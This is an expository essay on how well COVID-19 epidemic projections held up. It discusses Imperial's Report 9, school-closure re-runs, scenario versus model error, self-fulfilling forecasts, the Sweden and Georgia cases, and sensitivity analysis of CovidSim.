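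The first five months are a better test because there was no vaccine and no markedly different variant. The real lockdown was stricter than the modelled package, yet by August more people had died than the all-four column projects for two years at any R0 up to 2.4. The scenario may still explain part of the error, since a government that acted later than the highest threshold would see more deaths than any row shows. But the inputs may also have been wrong. The virus may have spread faster than the team assumed, and it may have infected more people by mid-March than the few recorded deaths implied.

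### Re-running the model with a higher R0

Rice, Wynne and colleagues, physicists at the University of Edinburgh, tested the inputs by rerunning the model in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). They used CovidSim, the public rewrite of Imperial's code, and first reproduced Report 9's main results closely. They then simulated all four measures for 91 days from 23 March and compared the simulated deaths with those recorded up to June. The best match came from an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, above Report 9's entire range, and an earlier start to the epidemic.

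Graeme Ackland, one of the four physicists, wrote in an opinion piece that with hindsight "the Imperial model has proved remarkably accurate". The University of Edinburgh's press release, *Shutting schools increases Covid-19 deaths, study finds*, likewise presented the results as verifying the original predictions. Both went further than the evidence allows, because the original predictions used R0 values of 2.0 to 2.6, while the re-run matched the deaths best with values not used in Report 9.

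The match is some evidence for the simulation's structure, because a badly wrong structure might have failed to reproduce the recorded deaths at any believable R0. A value of 3.5 was believable, since published estimates by March 2020 already ran from 2.1 to about 6.5. But Rice and colleagues set the size of the epidemic so that every run had about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, and they chose R0 by looking at the deaths up to June. That left only the shape of the curve after 9 April to test, and a modeller can often match a curve that smooth by adjusting R0. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that changing other parameters could also have fitted the data.

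The decline in deaths during a lockdown can fit more than one value of R0. If R0 is 2.4 and the lockdown cuts contacts by 67%, R falls to 0.8 and the epidemic shrinks. If R0 is 3.5 and the lockdown cuts contacts by 77%, R also falls to 0.8, and deaths decline at the same rate. The difference matters when the government relaxes its rules. If contacts rise to 60% below normal, an R0 of 2.4 gives an R of 0.96 and the epidemic keeps shrinking, while an R0 of 3.5 gives an R of 1.4 and a second wave begins. Growth before the lockdown could help show which R0 is right, but the UK was testing few people at that stage.

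A good overall fit can also hide an error inside the model. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, fitted several versions of a French COVID-19 model to total hospital admissions. One version assumed that people of different ages kept mixing as they had before the pandemic, with a single factor that scaled all contacts up or down. Its cumulative total was only about 2% too high, but it overestimated admissions of adults under 65 by 24% and underestimated those of older people by 10%. The researchers could see this because they had kept the admissions by age out of the fitting. Rice and colleagues held back no data for such a check. They could, for example, have fitted the model to deaths up to the end of April and then checked its predictions for May and June.

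They also argue that if better parameters were unavailable in early March, that was not a failure of the model. This is a fair defence of the model's structure, but ministers had to act on the whole projection, including its inputs. The chosen range for R0 was one of those inputs, and it was too narrow.

Readers can check the IFR without relying on the fit, because it depends much less on policy than the number of infections does. Rice and colleagues cite surveys from mid-2020 that found antibodies in about 5% of people, although the tests may have missed some infections, and their best fit implied about 10%. In a country of 67 million, 41,000 deaths would mean an IFR of 1.2% if 5% had caught the virus and 0.6% if 10% had. Report 9's figure of 0.9% is midway between these. The check is rough, and the many deaths in care homes, which the model did not represent, push the result upwards, but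 it supports one of the main inputs behind the 510,000. The projection that 81% would be infected is much harder to check, because it depends on everybody carrying on as normal.

### The finding on school closures

In the same re-run, closing schools increased the number of deaths, a result that made headlines. An earlier version of the paper, *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality* (2020), reports about 260,000 deaths in the simulated UK with people isolating when ill, households in quarantine and over-70s keeping their distance. Adding school closures raised the total to 350,000. This pattern was already in Report 9, where the package prevented 49% of deaths without closures and only 29% with them.

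The explanation is timing. Without closures, one large wave passed through the population while the over-70s were distancing. Most of those infected were young, few of them died, and their immunity then protected the old. Closures suppressed that wave, cutting deaths during it from 177,000 to 75,000 when the measures began early. When schools reopened, the virus spread among younger people. A month later the over-70s stopped distancing while many people were still infectious, and a third, deadlier peak followed. Rice and colleagues also tested whether children at home were infecting their parents and grandparents. Raising household contacts to as much as double the normal level made little difference.

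All of this assumes that the measures end after three or four months and never return. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick objected that the extra deaths came from a large second wave that the simulated government did nothing to control. Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh called the scenario probably unrealistic and warned against reading it as a prediction, though he thought it showed that a lockdown alone is not a long-term solution.

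Report 9's suppression results support Keeling. In those runs, the measures return whenever intensive care fills up, and adding closures to the other three measures reduces deaths at an R0 of 2.4 from at least 85,000 to at most 39,000. So in the same model, closures increase deaths if every measure ends for good in the summer, but reduce them if the government reimposes measures later, as the UK did in the autumn of 2020.

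In a reply to readers in The BMJ, the Edinburgh team agreed that the speed and height of the second wave were very sensitive to when measures ended, and said this was why they had not presented those results as conclusions. But they did present the extra deaths from school closures as a conclusion, and those deaths occur in the second wave.

*Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a later modelling study of 74 countries, compared the closures each country actually imposed between 2020 and 2022 with a counterfactual in which schools stayed open. Its median estimate is that closures increased deaths by 7% in the UK and reduced them by 73% in Thailand. The Edinburgh result was also an increase, but a much larger one of 35%.

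### Separating scenario error from model error

What is missing for Report 9 is a run of the original model, with its original inputs, under the restrictions and behaviour that actually occurred. Rice and colleagues came close, but they changed R0 and the start of the epidemic along with the policy. With such a re-run, the gap between outcome and projection splits into two parts:

outcome − projection = (outcome − re-run) + (re-run − projection)

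The difference between the outcome and the re-run is model error, which here includes wrong input values. The difference between the re-run and the projection is scenario error. In the invented country, the group projected 88,000 deaths and 31,000 people died. Suppose a re-run with people's actual contacts gives 40,000. The projection was then 57,000 too high, of which 48,000 was scenario error and 9,000 was model error.

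The two errors can also cancel. If the group had projected 30,000 deaths and the re-run gave 15,000, the original figure would look accurate next to the actual 31,000, even though the model had missed about half the deaths. A projection close to the outcome therefore shouldn't count in the model's favor until someone has checked whether its conditions were met.

Howerton and colleagues applied this idea on a large scale in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. The hub asked four to nine teams at a time to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same scenarios, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. It released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Nearly every round had four scenarios, combining two values of one uncertain condition with two values of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or a less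 transmissible variant.

The evaluation first checks whether each pair of scenario assumptions "bracketed" reality, meaning that the true value fell between them. For example, assumed uptakes of 70% and 80% bracket an actual uptake of 76%. The 14 rounds contained 28 pairs of assumptions, of which 19 could be checked against data, and 14 of those 19 bracketed reality. This is a respectable record, but a pair counted as a success even if weekly vaccination stayed between the assumed values for only half the period. The nine unchecked pairs matter too, because several concerned how far people would comply with restrictions, and behaviour was also the condition that mattered most for the 510,000 projection. Howerton and colleagues found no suitable data on compliance.

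New variants were the main reason events departed from the scenarios' assumptions, and they caused large departures in seven of the 14 rounds. Unexpected variants arrived a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16 weeks into the projection period. The hub took about five weeks to publish results after finishing a scenario. It cancelled another round because Omicron appeared before the release.

The evaluators judged the models only on "plausible scenario-weeks", where a scenario-week is one scenario's projection for one week. They first dropped the 79 of 400 weeks that came after an unexpected variant had come to cause more than half of infections. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the truth, or two scenarios if the data did not show which was closer. For example, if actual vaccine uptake was 76% and the scenarios assumed 70% or 80%, they would keep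 the 80% projections and ignore the others, even if a 70% projection came closer to the actual number of hospital admissions.

In these weeks, the 95% intervals of the hub's ensemble contained about 79% of outcomes, while those of the median single model contained about 40%. Since the scenarios were roughly right, most of this overconfidence probably came from the models. Each team's range reflected the uncertainty within its own model but left out the possibility that another team's model was better.

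The ensemble did better because of how it combined the teams' projections. Suppose one model gives an interval of 100 to 200 deaths and another gives 400 to 500. Averaging the endpoints gives 250 to 350, a range that neither team considers likely. The hub instead averaged the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible number of deaths, after trimming the extremes. With these two models, that would give an interval of about 100 to 500, which reflects their disagreement.

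The ensemble also beat a no-change baseline, with 46% less error for cases, 39% less for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths, but it identified only 24% of the periods in which the numbers rose. The Delta wave is an example of model error. The scenarios bracketed Delta's transmissibility, but the models still missed the timing and size of the wave, perhaps because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people relaxed during the quiet early summer. The scenarios also bracketed Omicron's properties, and the projections followed that wave well for three months.

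### Does choosing the weeks afterwards flatter the models?

The hub published projections for four scenarios, and the evaluators picked the best-matching one after they knew what had happened. A forecaster has to commit to one account of the future beforehand. Howerton and colleagues concede that this difference may "tip the scales" in favour of projections over forecasts. The hub's ensemble still had 41% to 104% more error than four-week forecasts for the same weeks, though those forecasts usually had more recent data.

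This selection favors the models less than it might seem to, because the evaluators chose scenarios by their assumptions rather than by how well the projections matched the outcome. Picking the closest of the four projections to the recorded deaths would have made almost any set of models look good. If the chosen scenarios were the most realistic and the models were sound, the chosen projections should have scored best, and they did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a less realistic scenario or a longer set of weeks gave a better score, which suggests that some projections were right for the wrong reasons.

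The method can also understate how well the models performed. Because there are no usable data on compliance, an unexpected change in people's behaviour counts as model error. So does the effect of a new variant until that variant causes half of all infections. The 79% figure is therefore best read as coverage when the measured conditions were about right. A minister cannot use it to judge how often a published projection will contain the outcome, because nobody knows in advance which scenario will prove plausible or when the next variant will make it implausible.

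### Testing models with the policies actually adopted

Howerton and colleagues suggest that re-running the models with the conditions that occurred might give a better test. Some research from 2026 does this with the actual policies, but not the actual behaviour. The French model of Mao and colleagues uses a large language model to estimate which of their usual contacts people would keep under given rules and infection levels. An ordinary epidemic model then estimates hospital admissions from those contacts.

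The researchers started the model in each of 13 successive weeks of autumn 2020, giving it the policies that France went on to adopt but not the later hospital admissions. The average error was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four, and the 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes. They also ran the model as a forecaster, without the future policies. The largest errors then came from forecasts made in October, just before the second lockdown. Those forecasts used a scenario in which the existing rules continued, so they projected too many contacts, and this evidently caused much of the error in those weeks.

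A weakness specific to this approach is that the language models had probably read about the pandemic during training and might have known how the French responded. The researchers hid the dates and the name of the disease, and the results changed little when they removed more clues or told the models which epidemic it was. They accept that only a new epidemic could show whether prior knowledge affected the results.

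Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, compared US forecasting models with and without information about each week's policies, over 12 weeks and under conditions outside the training data. On data from the Omicron period, the policy information reduced the average error of MechBayes, a compartmental model, by 37% and that of EARTH, a neural network, by 17%. But EARTH without the information had less than half the error of MechBayes with it. So MechBayes's error was due more to the model itself than to not knowing the policy.

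A model can pass these tests and still be wrong about a policy that nobody tried. Mao and colleagues estimate that France would have had 46% more hospital admissions over four weeks if it had kept its late-October rules instead of locking down. They say that success under the actual policies does not establish that such figures are accurate. The earlier calculation shows why, since its two lockdowns produced identical declines but opposite results once the rules changed.

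The gap is wider for EpiWorld, which also uses a language model to propose policies. In its simulation of the real US epidemic, these policies reduced hospital admissions over eight weeks by 59% compared with the historical policies. Memon and colleagues checked their ranking of policies in a separate simulator, but only for artificial epidemics, because no simulator can provide the true ranking for the real epidemic. When the model's forecasts could be compared with actual outcomes, its 95% intervals contained only about 68% of them.

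## Forecasts that change behaviour

A projection can change people's behaviour so that its conditions no longer hold. If a modelling group warns of 88,000 deaths and frightened people stay at home, the warning has helped to lower the toll. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that altered the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

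A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely. For example, drivers who hear that a road is clear may switch to it and fill it up. Warnings about epidemics are also mostly self-defeating. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the outcome more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton coined this term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with an imaginary bank run, in which depositors wrongly believe the bank is failing, withdraw their money and so make it fail. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination.

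### When a published forecast can come true

Suppose the number of deaths in an epidemic depends on the published forecast F as follows:

deaths = 100,000 − 0.8F

In a simple example, 100,000 people die if no forecast is published, and each death forecast prevents 0.8 deaths by making people more cautious. A group that ignores this effect forecasts 100,000 deaths, and 20,000 people die. A forecast of 20,000 would also have been wrong, because people would have been less cautious and 84,000 would have died. A forecast of F deaths is correct only if F = 100,000 − 0.8F, which gives F = 100,000/1.8, or about 55,600.

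Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, showed that such a fixed point exists if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast, so that a slightly different forecast never causes a sudden jump. For a single number, the proof can be sketched as a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from zero to the largest possible value. The line showing the outcome for each forecast runs unbroken from the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome.

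Government decisions often do cause jumps. Suppose ministers order a lockdown if the forecast is above 50,000 deaths, and that 20,000 people die with the lockdown and 80,000 without it. Any forecast above 50,000 then leads to 20,000 deaths and any other forecast leads to 80,000, so no published figure can be correct. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found a further limit to the result, showing that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still held, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version.

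Finding the fixed point is a separate problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied it for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, since companies routinely retrain a model after its predictions have changed the data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and they proved that repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. In the example above, if the group always published the last outcome as its next forecast, its forecasts would go from 100,000 to 20,000, 84,000, 32,800 and 73,760, gradually approaching 55,600. If the 0.8 were 1.2, the fixed point would be about 45,500, but the forecasts would alternate between 100,000 and zero indefinitely. Forecasters of weekly deaths get many rounds in which to learn how the public reacts, but an epidemic has only one total toll, so the group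 would have to know the 0.8 before publishing anything.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump. In the lockdown example, the group could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 50,000 or 50,001. The lockdown would follow half the time, and the average toll over many epidemics would be 50,000, as forecast. But the toll in any one epidemic would be 20,000 with a lockdown or 80,000 without one, so a hospital couldn't use the forecast to plan.

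### Whether to aim for the forecast that comes true

A public health agency should not make this its goal. In the first example, the forecast of 55,600 is perfectly accurate, but about 35,600 more people die than if the agency had published 100,000. Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion in general terms: forecasts that match their outcomes are always achievable but often undesirable, and they can even explain none of the variation in outcomes. In Merton's bank example, if depositors believe whatever they hear, forecasts of certain failure and certain survival both come true. A forecast of a 50% chance of failure might also be calibrated, if it leaves depositors so undecided that the bank fails half the time, but it would give no one any information about whether the bank will fail.

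The alternative is to choose the number for its effect, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), who harshly criticise pandemic models in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, allow that a wrong doomsday prediction may encourage better hygiene, though they think it does harm when leaders take it too seriously. But steering works only while people believe the forecasts. If the public sees 20,000 deaths after a forecast of 100,000, the 0.8 may fall to 0.3 next time, and 70,000 people would then die after the same forecast. The example also ignores the lost work and missed medical care that caution causes.

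It is more honest to publish a projection and a forecast together: 100,000 deaths if nobody changes their habits, and 20,000 if people react to that danger as the group expects. Some people may still relax when they read the lower figure, but neither figure is deceptive, and anyone can later check the assumption about behaviour that separates them.

### The defence that people heeded the warning

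When deaths turn out far lower than projected, modellers and their supporters often reply that the projection looks wrong only because people acted on it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) uses disease forecasting as its opening example of this. A forecast can lead to drastic public health action, and may then appear to have been off largely because of that action. The defence has three premises:

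1. The projection was sound, meaning that roughly the projected number would have died under the stated conditions.
2. People changed their behaviour, so the conditions did not hold.
3. The change in behaviour caused the shortfall.

Evidence that the projection was sound has to come from something other than the disputed death toll, such as antibody surveys or a comparable place where people did not change their habits. To show that behaviour changed, researchers need measurements of contacts, such as diaries or phone data, and people's own reports may not be enough. Memon and colleagues cite a national study in Kenya in which 12% of people reported not wearing masks, while direct observation found that nearly 90% were not complying. To show that behaviour caused the shortfall, modellers need to re-run the model with the measured contacts, the kind of re-run that Report 9 lacks. The timing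 must also fit, because a fall in contacts cannot explain a fall in infections that began before it.

Without independent measurements, modellers can infer the change in behaviour from the shortfall in deaths, so the defence that behaviour changed can never fail. In the invented country, the group projected 88,000 deaths. Under the SIR equations, a toll of 60,000 would imply a 36% cut in contacts, 31,000 a 50% cut, and 10,000 a 56% cut. Some cut in contacts will explain any toll below 88,000, even one that was low because the virus was milder than the group thought. The measurements must also be precise, because a survey that put the cut at between 45% and 55% would be consistent with anything from about 14,000 to 44,000 deaths.

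Crediting the modellers with saving lives also assumes that people changed their behaviour because of the projection. They might instead have been responding to news from Italian hospitals. If so, publishing the projection saved no lives, though the model could still be sound.

Sweden and the US state of Georgia are both good tests of the defence. Sweden's government did not follow the advice and Georgia's lifted its controls early, so new restrictions cannot account for the shortfall in either place.

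### Sweden in spring 2020

Sweden did not impose a general lockdown in spring 2020. In April, researchers adapted Imperial's simulation to the country and projected 96,000 deaths by 1 July under the policy then in force, with a 95% interval of 52,000 to 183,000. They also projected that demand for intensive care in May would be more than 40 times pre-pandemic capacity. They modelled the policy as closing upper secondary schools and universities, keeping most people with symptoms at home, and reducing over-70s' contacts outside the home by 75%, with everyone else behaving as normal. Removing these measures from the simulation raised projected deaths by less than a fifth.

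According to *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, fewer than 5,000 people in Sweden had died of COVID-19 by 18 June, and at least 20% of intensive care capacity was unused at the peak. The projected toll was about 19 times too high, and the lower end of its interval was more than ten times too high. Sweden broadly kept to the modelled policy, so government action explains little of the gap, which leaves voluntary caution and errors in the model as the remaining explanations.

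Two of the modellers, Peter Kasson and Lynn Kamerlin, attributed the gap to caution. In Uppsala University's *Voluntary measures to prevent Coronavirus infection were very effective* (2020), Kasson acknowledged that they had expected many more deaths, and the university reported that the model fitted better once it included voluntary measures. According to the abstract of their paper, *Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures* (2020), the versions of the model closest to the recorded deaths imply that large parts of the population isolated themselves. This infers the caution from the deaths, which is the circular step described above.

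Kamerlin also cited independent evidence from studies of movement, which indicated that at least a third of Swedes had reduced their exposure at work and in other social situations. It is doubtful, though, that a change of this size could account for such a large gap. In the simple SIR model with an R0 of 2.4, even if a third of the population withdrew from all contact, R would fall only to 1.6 and about 43% of people would eventually catch the virus, roughly half the figure with no change in behaviour. The true share of cautious Swedes may have been well above a third, and a slower epidemic would have pushed some deaths past 1 July. Still, the 19-fold gap probably came partly from the model. Its versions assumed that infections were doubling every three or five days, and projected that half of all susceptible people would be infected by the last third of April.

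When the modellers published the projection, they wrote that a divergence from events would expose errors in the reported data or in what scientists knew about the virus. They did not list behaviour as a possible cause. Their later account would be more convincing if they had stated beforehand how large a shortfall a given amount of caution would explain.

The intensive care figures are weaker evidence against the model than they look. Many Swedes who died had never been in intensive care, and Kasson and Kamerlin inferred that doctors considered patients' chances of survival before admitting them. Some beds were therefore empty because doctors did not admit some seriously ill patients. Selective admission cannot explain the low number of deaths, because it would have increased them.

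There is also little sign that Swedes were responding to this projection. It dates from 10 April and predicted that half the country would be infected before the end of the month, so it had little time to change the course of the wave. Kasson and Kamerlin credit people's voluntary measures but do not claim that their own warning prompted them.

### Georgia's reopening

Georgia began reopening businesses on 24 April 2020, earlier than most states and against much expert advice. Ioannidis and colleagues wrote that a model from Massachusetts General Hospital had predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of the reopening, and that the actual number was 896. Taken at face value, the prediction was too high by a factor of 26.

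The original projections appeared in Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Online COVID-19 Model Reveals How Lifting or Extending Different Social-Distancing Measures*, a press release of 24 April 2020. The hospital and its partners at Georgia Tech warned that "even lifting restrictions gradually over the next month" could result in over 23,000 deaths, while keeping them until July could result in about 2,000. The month referred to the lifting of restrictions. The release gave no date for the deaths, but local news reports did. 11Alive's *COVID-19 simulator sees a second wave of cases in Georgia* reported that the simulator projected more than 23,000 deaths by August if the state lifted restrictions in four weeks, and 1,940 if it kept them for twelve. Turgay Ayer of Georgia Tech expected the spike two to three months after restrictions ended. In WSB-TV's *New research model predicts second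 COVID-19 wave in Georgia*, he gave a figure of "as many as 20,000 deaths by the end of August". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described a later run in which deaths rose slowly through July and then passed 10,000 in August.

The 896 deaths in the first month therefore don't refute the forecast, because the simulator projected the surge for much later. The right comparison is with the 5,000 to 6,000 deaths Georgia had recorded by the end of August. The forecast was still about four times too high, which is a serious error but much smaller than the critics reported.

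Continued caution might explain the rest. Georgia met the legal condition, since its shelter-in-place order lapsed for most residents at the end of April, about four weeks before the scenario lifted restrictions. But people had not simply been following orders. According to the University of Georgia's *Study projects 1,500 additional deaths in Georgia following relaxation in social distancing*, movement fell steadily from the beginning of March to 57% of its normal level on 11 April. The statewide order began only on 3 April, so much of the fall came before it, although some cities and schools had closed earlier. Movement then started to rise while the order was still in force, and reached about 74% of normal. These figures are evidence of some voluntary caution in spring, but they don't show how careful Georgians were in July, when the second wave came.

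Other projections for the state depended explicitly on behaviour. A separate Georgia Tech model, described in The Albany Herald's *Georgia Tech model predicts jump in COVID cases, deaths in state*, projected 6,100 to 17,900 deaths by mid-August, depending on how much people distanced. Fewer than 5,000 had died by then, so even the lowest figure was too high. IHME's projection was closer. SouthGATV's *Georgia’s daily coronavirus deaths will nearly double by August* reported it as 4,691 deaths by August with distancing relaxed from 1 May, and the count in early August was roughly 4,000. IHME assumed that many Georgians would stay at home anyway and that summer heat would suppress the virus. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the July wave, so the projection's accuracy may have been partly luck.

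Even if the defence is true, it is a problem for the simulator, which its makers built to help officials choose when to lift restrictions. The simulator attributed a difference of about 21,000 deaths to that choice. If Georgians stayed careful without an order, the model of the disease may still be sound, but its estimate of the order's effect is not. The direction of the warning held up better, since a second wave followed and the toll was well above 2,000. Nobody knows how much smaller the wave would have been if the restrictions had stayed.

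### Voluntary caution as a missing variable

Many pandemic models, including the uncontrolled scenario in Imperial's Report 9, left out the caution that people show without an order. This inflates the projected toll without restrictions, and it also inflates the apparent effect of the restrictions. In the invented country, suppose that fear alone would have led people to cut their contacts by a third, and that the government's order brought the total cut to a half. The SIR model gives these final tolls:

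| Behaviour | R at the start | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their habits | 2.4 | 88,000 |
| Voluntary caution only | 1.6 | 64,000 |
| Voluntary caution and the order | 1.2 | 31,000 |

The ministers compared the actual toll with the first row and claimed to have saved 57,000 lives. The order saved 33,000, and the other 24,000 people would have lived without it. The error grows with the amount of voluntary caution, because an order doesn't change the behaviour of people who are already staying home. This error is one source of the disputes over what lockdowns achieved.

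According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME's original team criticised compartmental models for projecting millions of American deaths on the assumption of random mixing, which left out changes in behaviour. The team's own curve-fitting includes whatever caution people had shown in the places that supplied the curves, but it cannot separate that caution from the effect of local orders.

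Modellers can also put caution into the equations. One simple way is to let contacts fall as daily deaths, D, rise:

R = R0s / (1 + kD)

As before, s is the susceptible share, and k measures how strongly people react to each daily death. People become more careful as deaths rise, which lowers R, and relax as deaths fall, which raises it again. Daily deaths therefore tend towards the level at which R is 1, D = (R0s − 1)/k. With an R0 of 2.4, nearly everyone still susceptible and k equal to 0.014, that is about 100 deaths a day. If people react twice as strongly, it is about 50. So the toll over the first few months depends on k as well as on the biology of the virus, and early in an epidemic nobody has measured k.

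Later research suggests that including such feedback improves forecasts. In a study of France, Mao and colleagues had to scale contacts down to a median of 48% of their pre-pandemic level to reproduce hospital admissions. Over four-week forecasts, the version of their model in which contacts responded to the epidemic had a weighted interval score of 1,298, against 2,443 for a version that held the latest contacts fixed (lower is better). The responsive version also took account of the rules in force, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voluntary caution. Memon and colleagues complain that much scenario analysis still treats people as parameters rather than participants.

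Official advice makes the line between voluntary caution and orders harder to draw. Swedes who stayed at home because their public health agency asked them to did so voluntarily, but they might not have done so without being asked. Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked for that agency, judge in *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden* that its recommendations achieved a similar effect to strict legal measures in comparable countries. Kasson and Kamerlin conclude more narrowly that mild rules with voluntary caution did about as well as strict rules imposed late, but led to more deaths than strict rules imposed early and depended on the public's continued willingness.

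## Sensitivity to assumptions

Small errors in an epidemic model's inputs can become large errors in its output, because infections multiply. Cases that double every three days grow 1,024-fold in 30 days, while cases that double every five days grow 64-fold. A modeller with a week or two of patchy case counts could easily mistake one rate for the other, which would make the 30-day projection wrong by a factor of 16. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change.

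While an epidemic grows unchecked, the number of cases after t days is proportional to exp(αt), so a 1% error in the growth rate α changes the projected number of cases by roughly αt percent. If cases double every three days, the change is about 7% after 30 days and 15% after 60.

Later the epidemic runs short of people to infect, and the final toll depends much less on how fast it grew. In the SIR model of the invented country, raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.6 increases the toll without controls by only 3%, from 88,000 to about 90,000. But if people halve their contacts, the same change moves R from 1.2 to 1.3 and increases the toll by 35%, from 31,000 to 42,000. Report 9 shows a similar pattern, with the same increase in R0 adding 8% to its uncontrolled toll but 38% to its lowest toll with all four measures, from 8,700 to 12,000. Controls bring R close to 1, where a slight difference determines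 whether an epidemic grows or fades. Projections of what a policy will achieve can therefore be more sensitive to the assumed R0 than projections of what happens without one.

### Varying inputs one at a time and together

In the simplest sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one input, holds the rest fixed and records how the projection changes. This takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

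Suppose the modelling group in the invented country doesn't know whether one million or three million people will be infected, or whether the IFR is 0.5% or 1.5%. It considers the two values of each input equally likely and independent of each other. Multiplying infections by the IFR gives four possible tolls:

| | IFR 0.5% | IFR 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million infected | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 million infected | 15,000 | 45,000 |

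Raising either input alone adds 10,000 deaths to the initial 5,000. Someone who varied the inputs one at a time might conclude that raising both would give 25,000 deaths, but it gives 45,000.

Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs together and then divides the spread of the results among them. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output Y and an input X, it is

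S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

The numerator comes from fixing X at each of its values, averaging Y over the other inputs, and taking the variance of those averages. In the example, the average toll is 10,000 with one million infections and 30,000 with three million, so the variance of the averages is 100 million. The four tolls have a variance of 225 million, so the index for infections is 100/225, or 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.44 for the IFR. The remaining 0.11 comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

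The index means that if the group could learn the number of infections exactly, the variance of its projection would fall by 44% on average. Inputs with a high index are therefore good candidates to measure next.

An input's sensitivity index also depends on the range the modellers choose for each input. If earlier research had narrowed the IFR to either 0.8% or 1.2%, the index for infections would rise to 0.83 and the index for the IFR would fall to 0.13, even though the model had not changed. An input can therefore look unimportant because someone was overconfident about it and gave it too narrow a range.

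### Testing CovidSim's inputs

CovidSim has 940 inputs, too many to vary together. Even two values for each of 19 inputs would give more than 500,000 combinations. Edeling and colleagues first shortened the list with advice from the Imperial team, since many inputs, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the COVID-19 simulations. They then examined 60 inputs in trial analyses and kept the 19 that affected the results. They gave each one a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely. Their sampling method started with a single run and added more mainly for the inputs that affected the output, which limited the work to 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

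Both scenarios used all four of Report 9's measures. In the stricter one, R0 was 2.4, and distancing and closures began when 60 new patients a week entered intensive care. In the looser one, R0 was 2.6, and they began at 400 a week.

For the stricter scenario, Report 9 gave a figure of 8,700 deaths, and the current version of the code gives 9,500 with the original inputs. The mean of the 3,000 runs was almost double that. The published figure was near the lower end of the range that contained the middle 68% of results, while a few runs gave tolls five or six times higher. The results are probably lopsided for the same reason as in the SIR model, which is that some combinations of inputs can let a controlled epidemic grow out of control, but none can push deaths below zero.

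The researchers compared the spread of the inputs with the spread of the output by dividing each standard deviation by the corresponding mean. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs, which corresponds to a range of about a third either side of the middle value. For deaths, the ratio was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so CovidSim magnified the relative uncertainty by factors of 3.1 and 2.0. The factor was larger in the stricter scenario, again as the SIR model would suggest.

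Three inputs explained about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and about two thirds in the looser one. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the delay before sick people isolated, and how far social distancing reduced contacts. The latent period dominated only briefly at the start. The other two describe how people respond to policy, and no laboratory could have measured them in March 2020. The 19 first-order indices, which measure each input's effect on its own, accounted for a little under 80% of the variance in the stricter scenario and roughly 90% in the looser one. The rest came from interactions between inputs, which varying one input at a time would have missed.

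A minister who saw only the single run for the looser scenario might have expected 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs, the same model under the same policy could reach 50,000 deaths in less than 200 days, which a hospital planner would have needed to know.

Even these wide ranges captured the recorded deaths poorly. The looser scenario came closer, but the simulated epidemic began too slowly in both. The ranges allowed for uncertainty in 19 inputs but held R0 fixed at 2.4 or 2.6, whereas the Edinburgh re-run fitted the deaths best with values of 3.0 or more and an earlier start. Another 100,000 runs would have located the ends of the range more precisely without widening it. A range based on input uncertainty alone is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

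Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* describes how Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge re-ran the public code and obtained Report 9's results, mostly to within 5%. This answers the accusation that the program produced arbitrary numbers, but it does little to show how sensitive the results are to the inputs. A program can give the same results every time from the same inputs but very different results when those inputs change slightly.

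### How much lockdowns reduced transmission

Structural uncertainty, or doubt about the form of the model, is harder to test because no one can list every equation the model could have used. The best-documented example is a dispute over what Europe's first lockdowns achieved.

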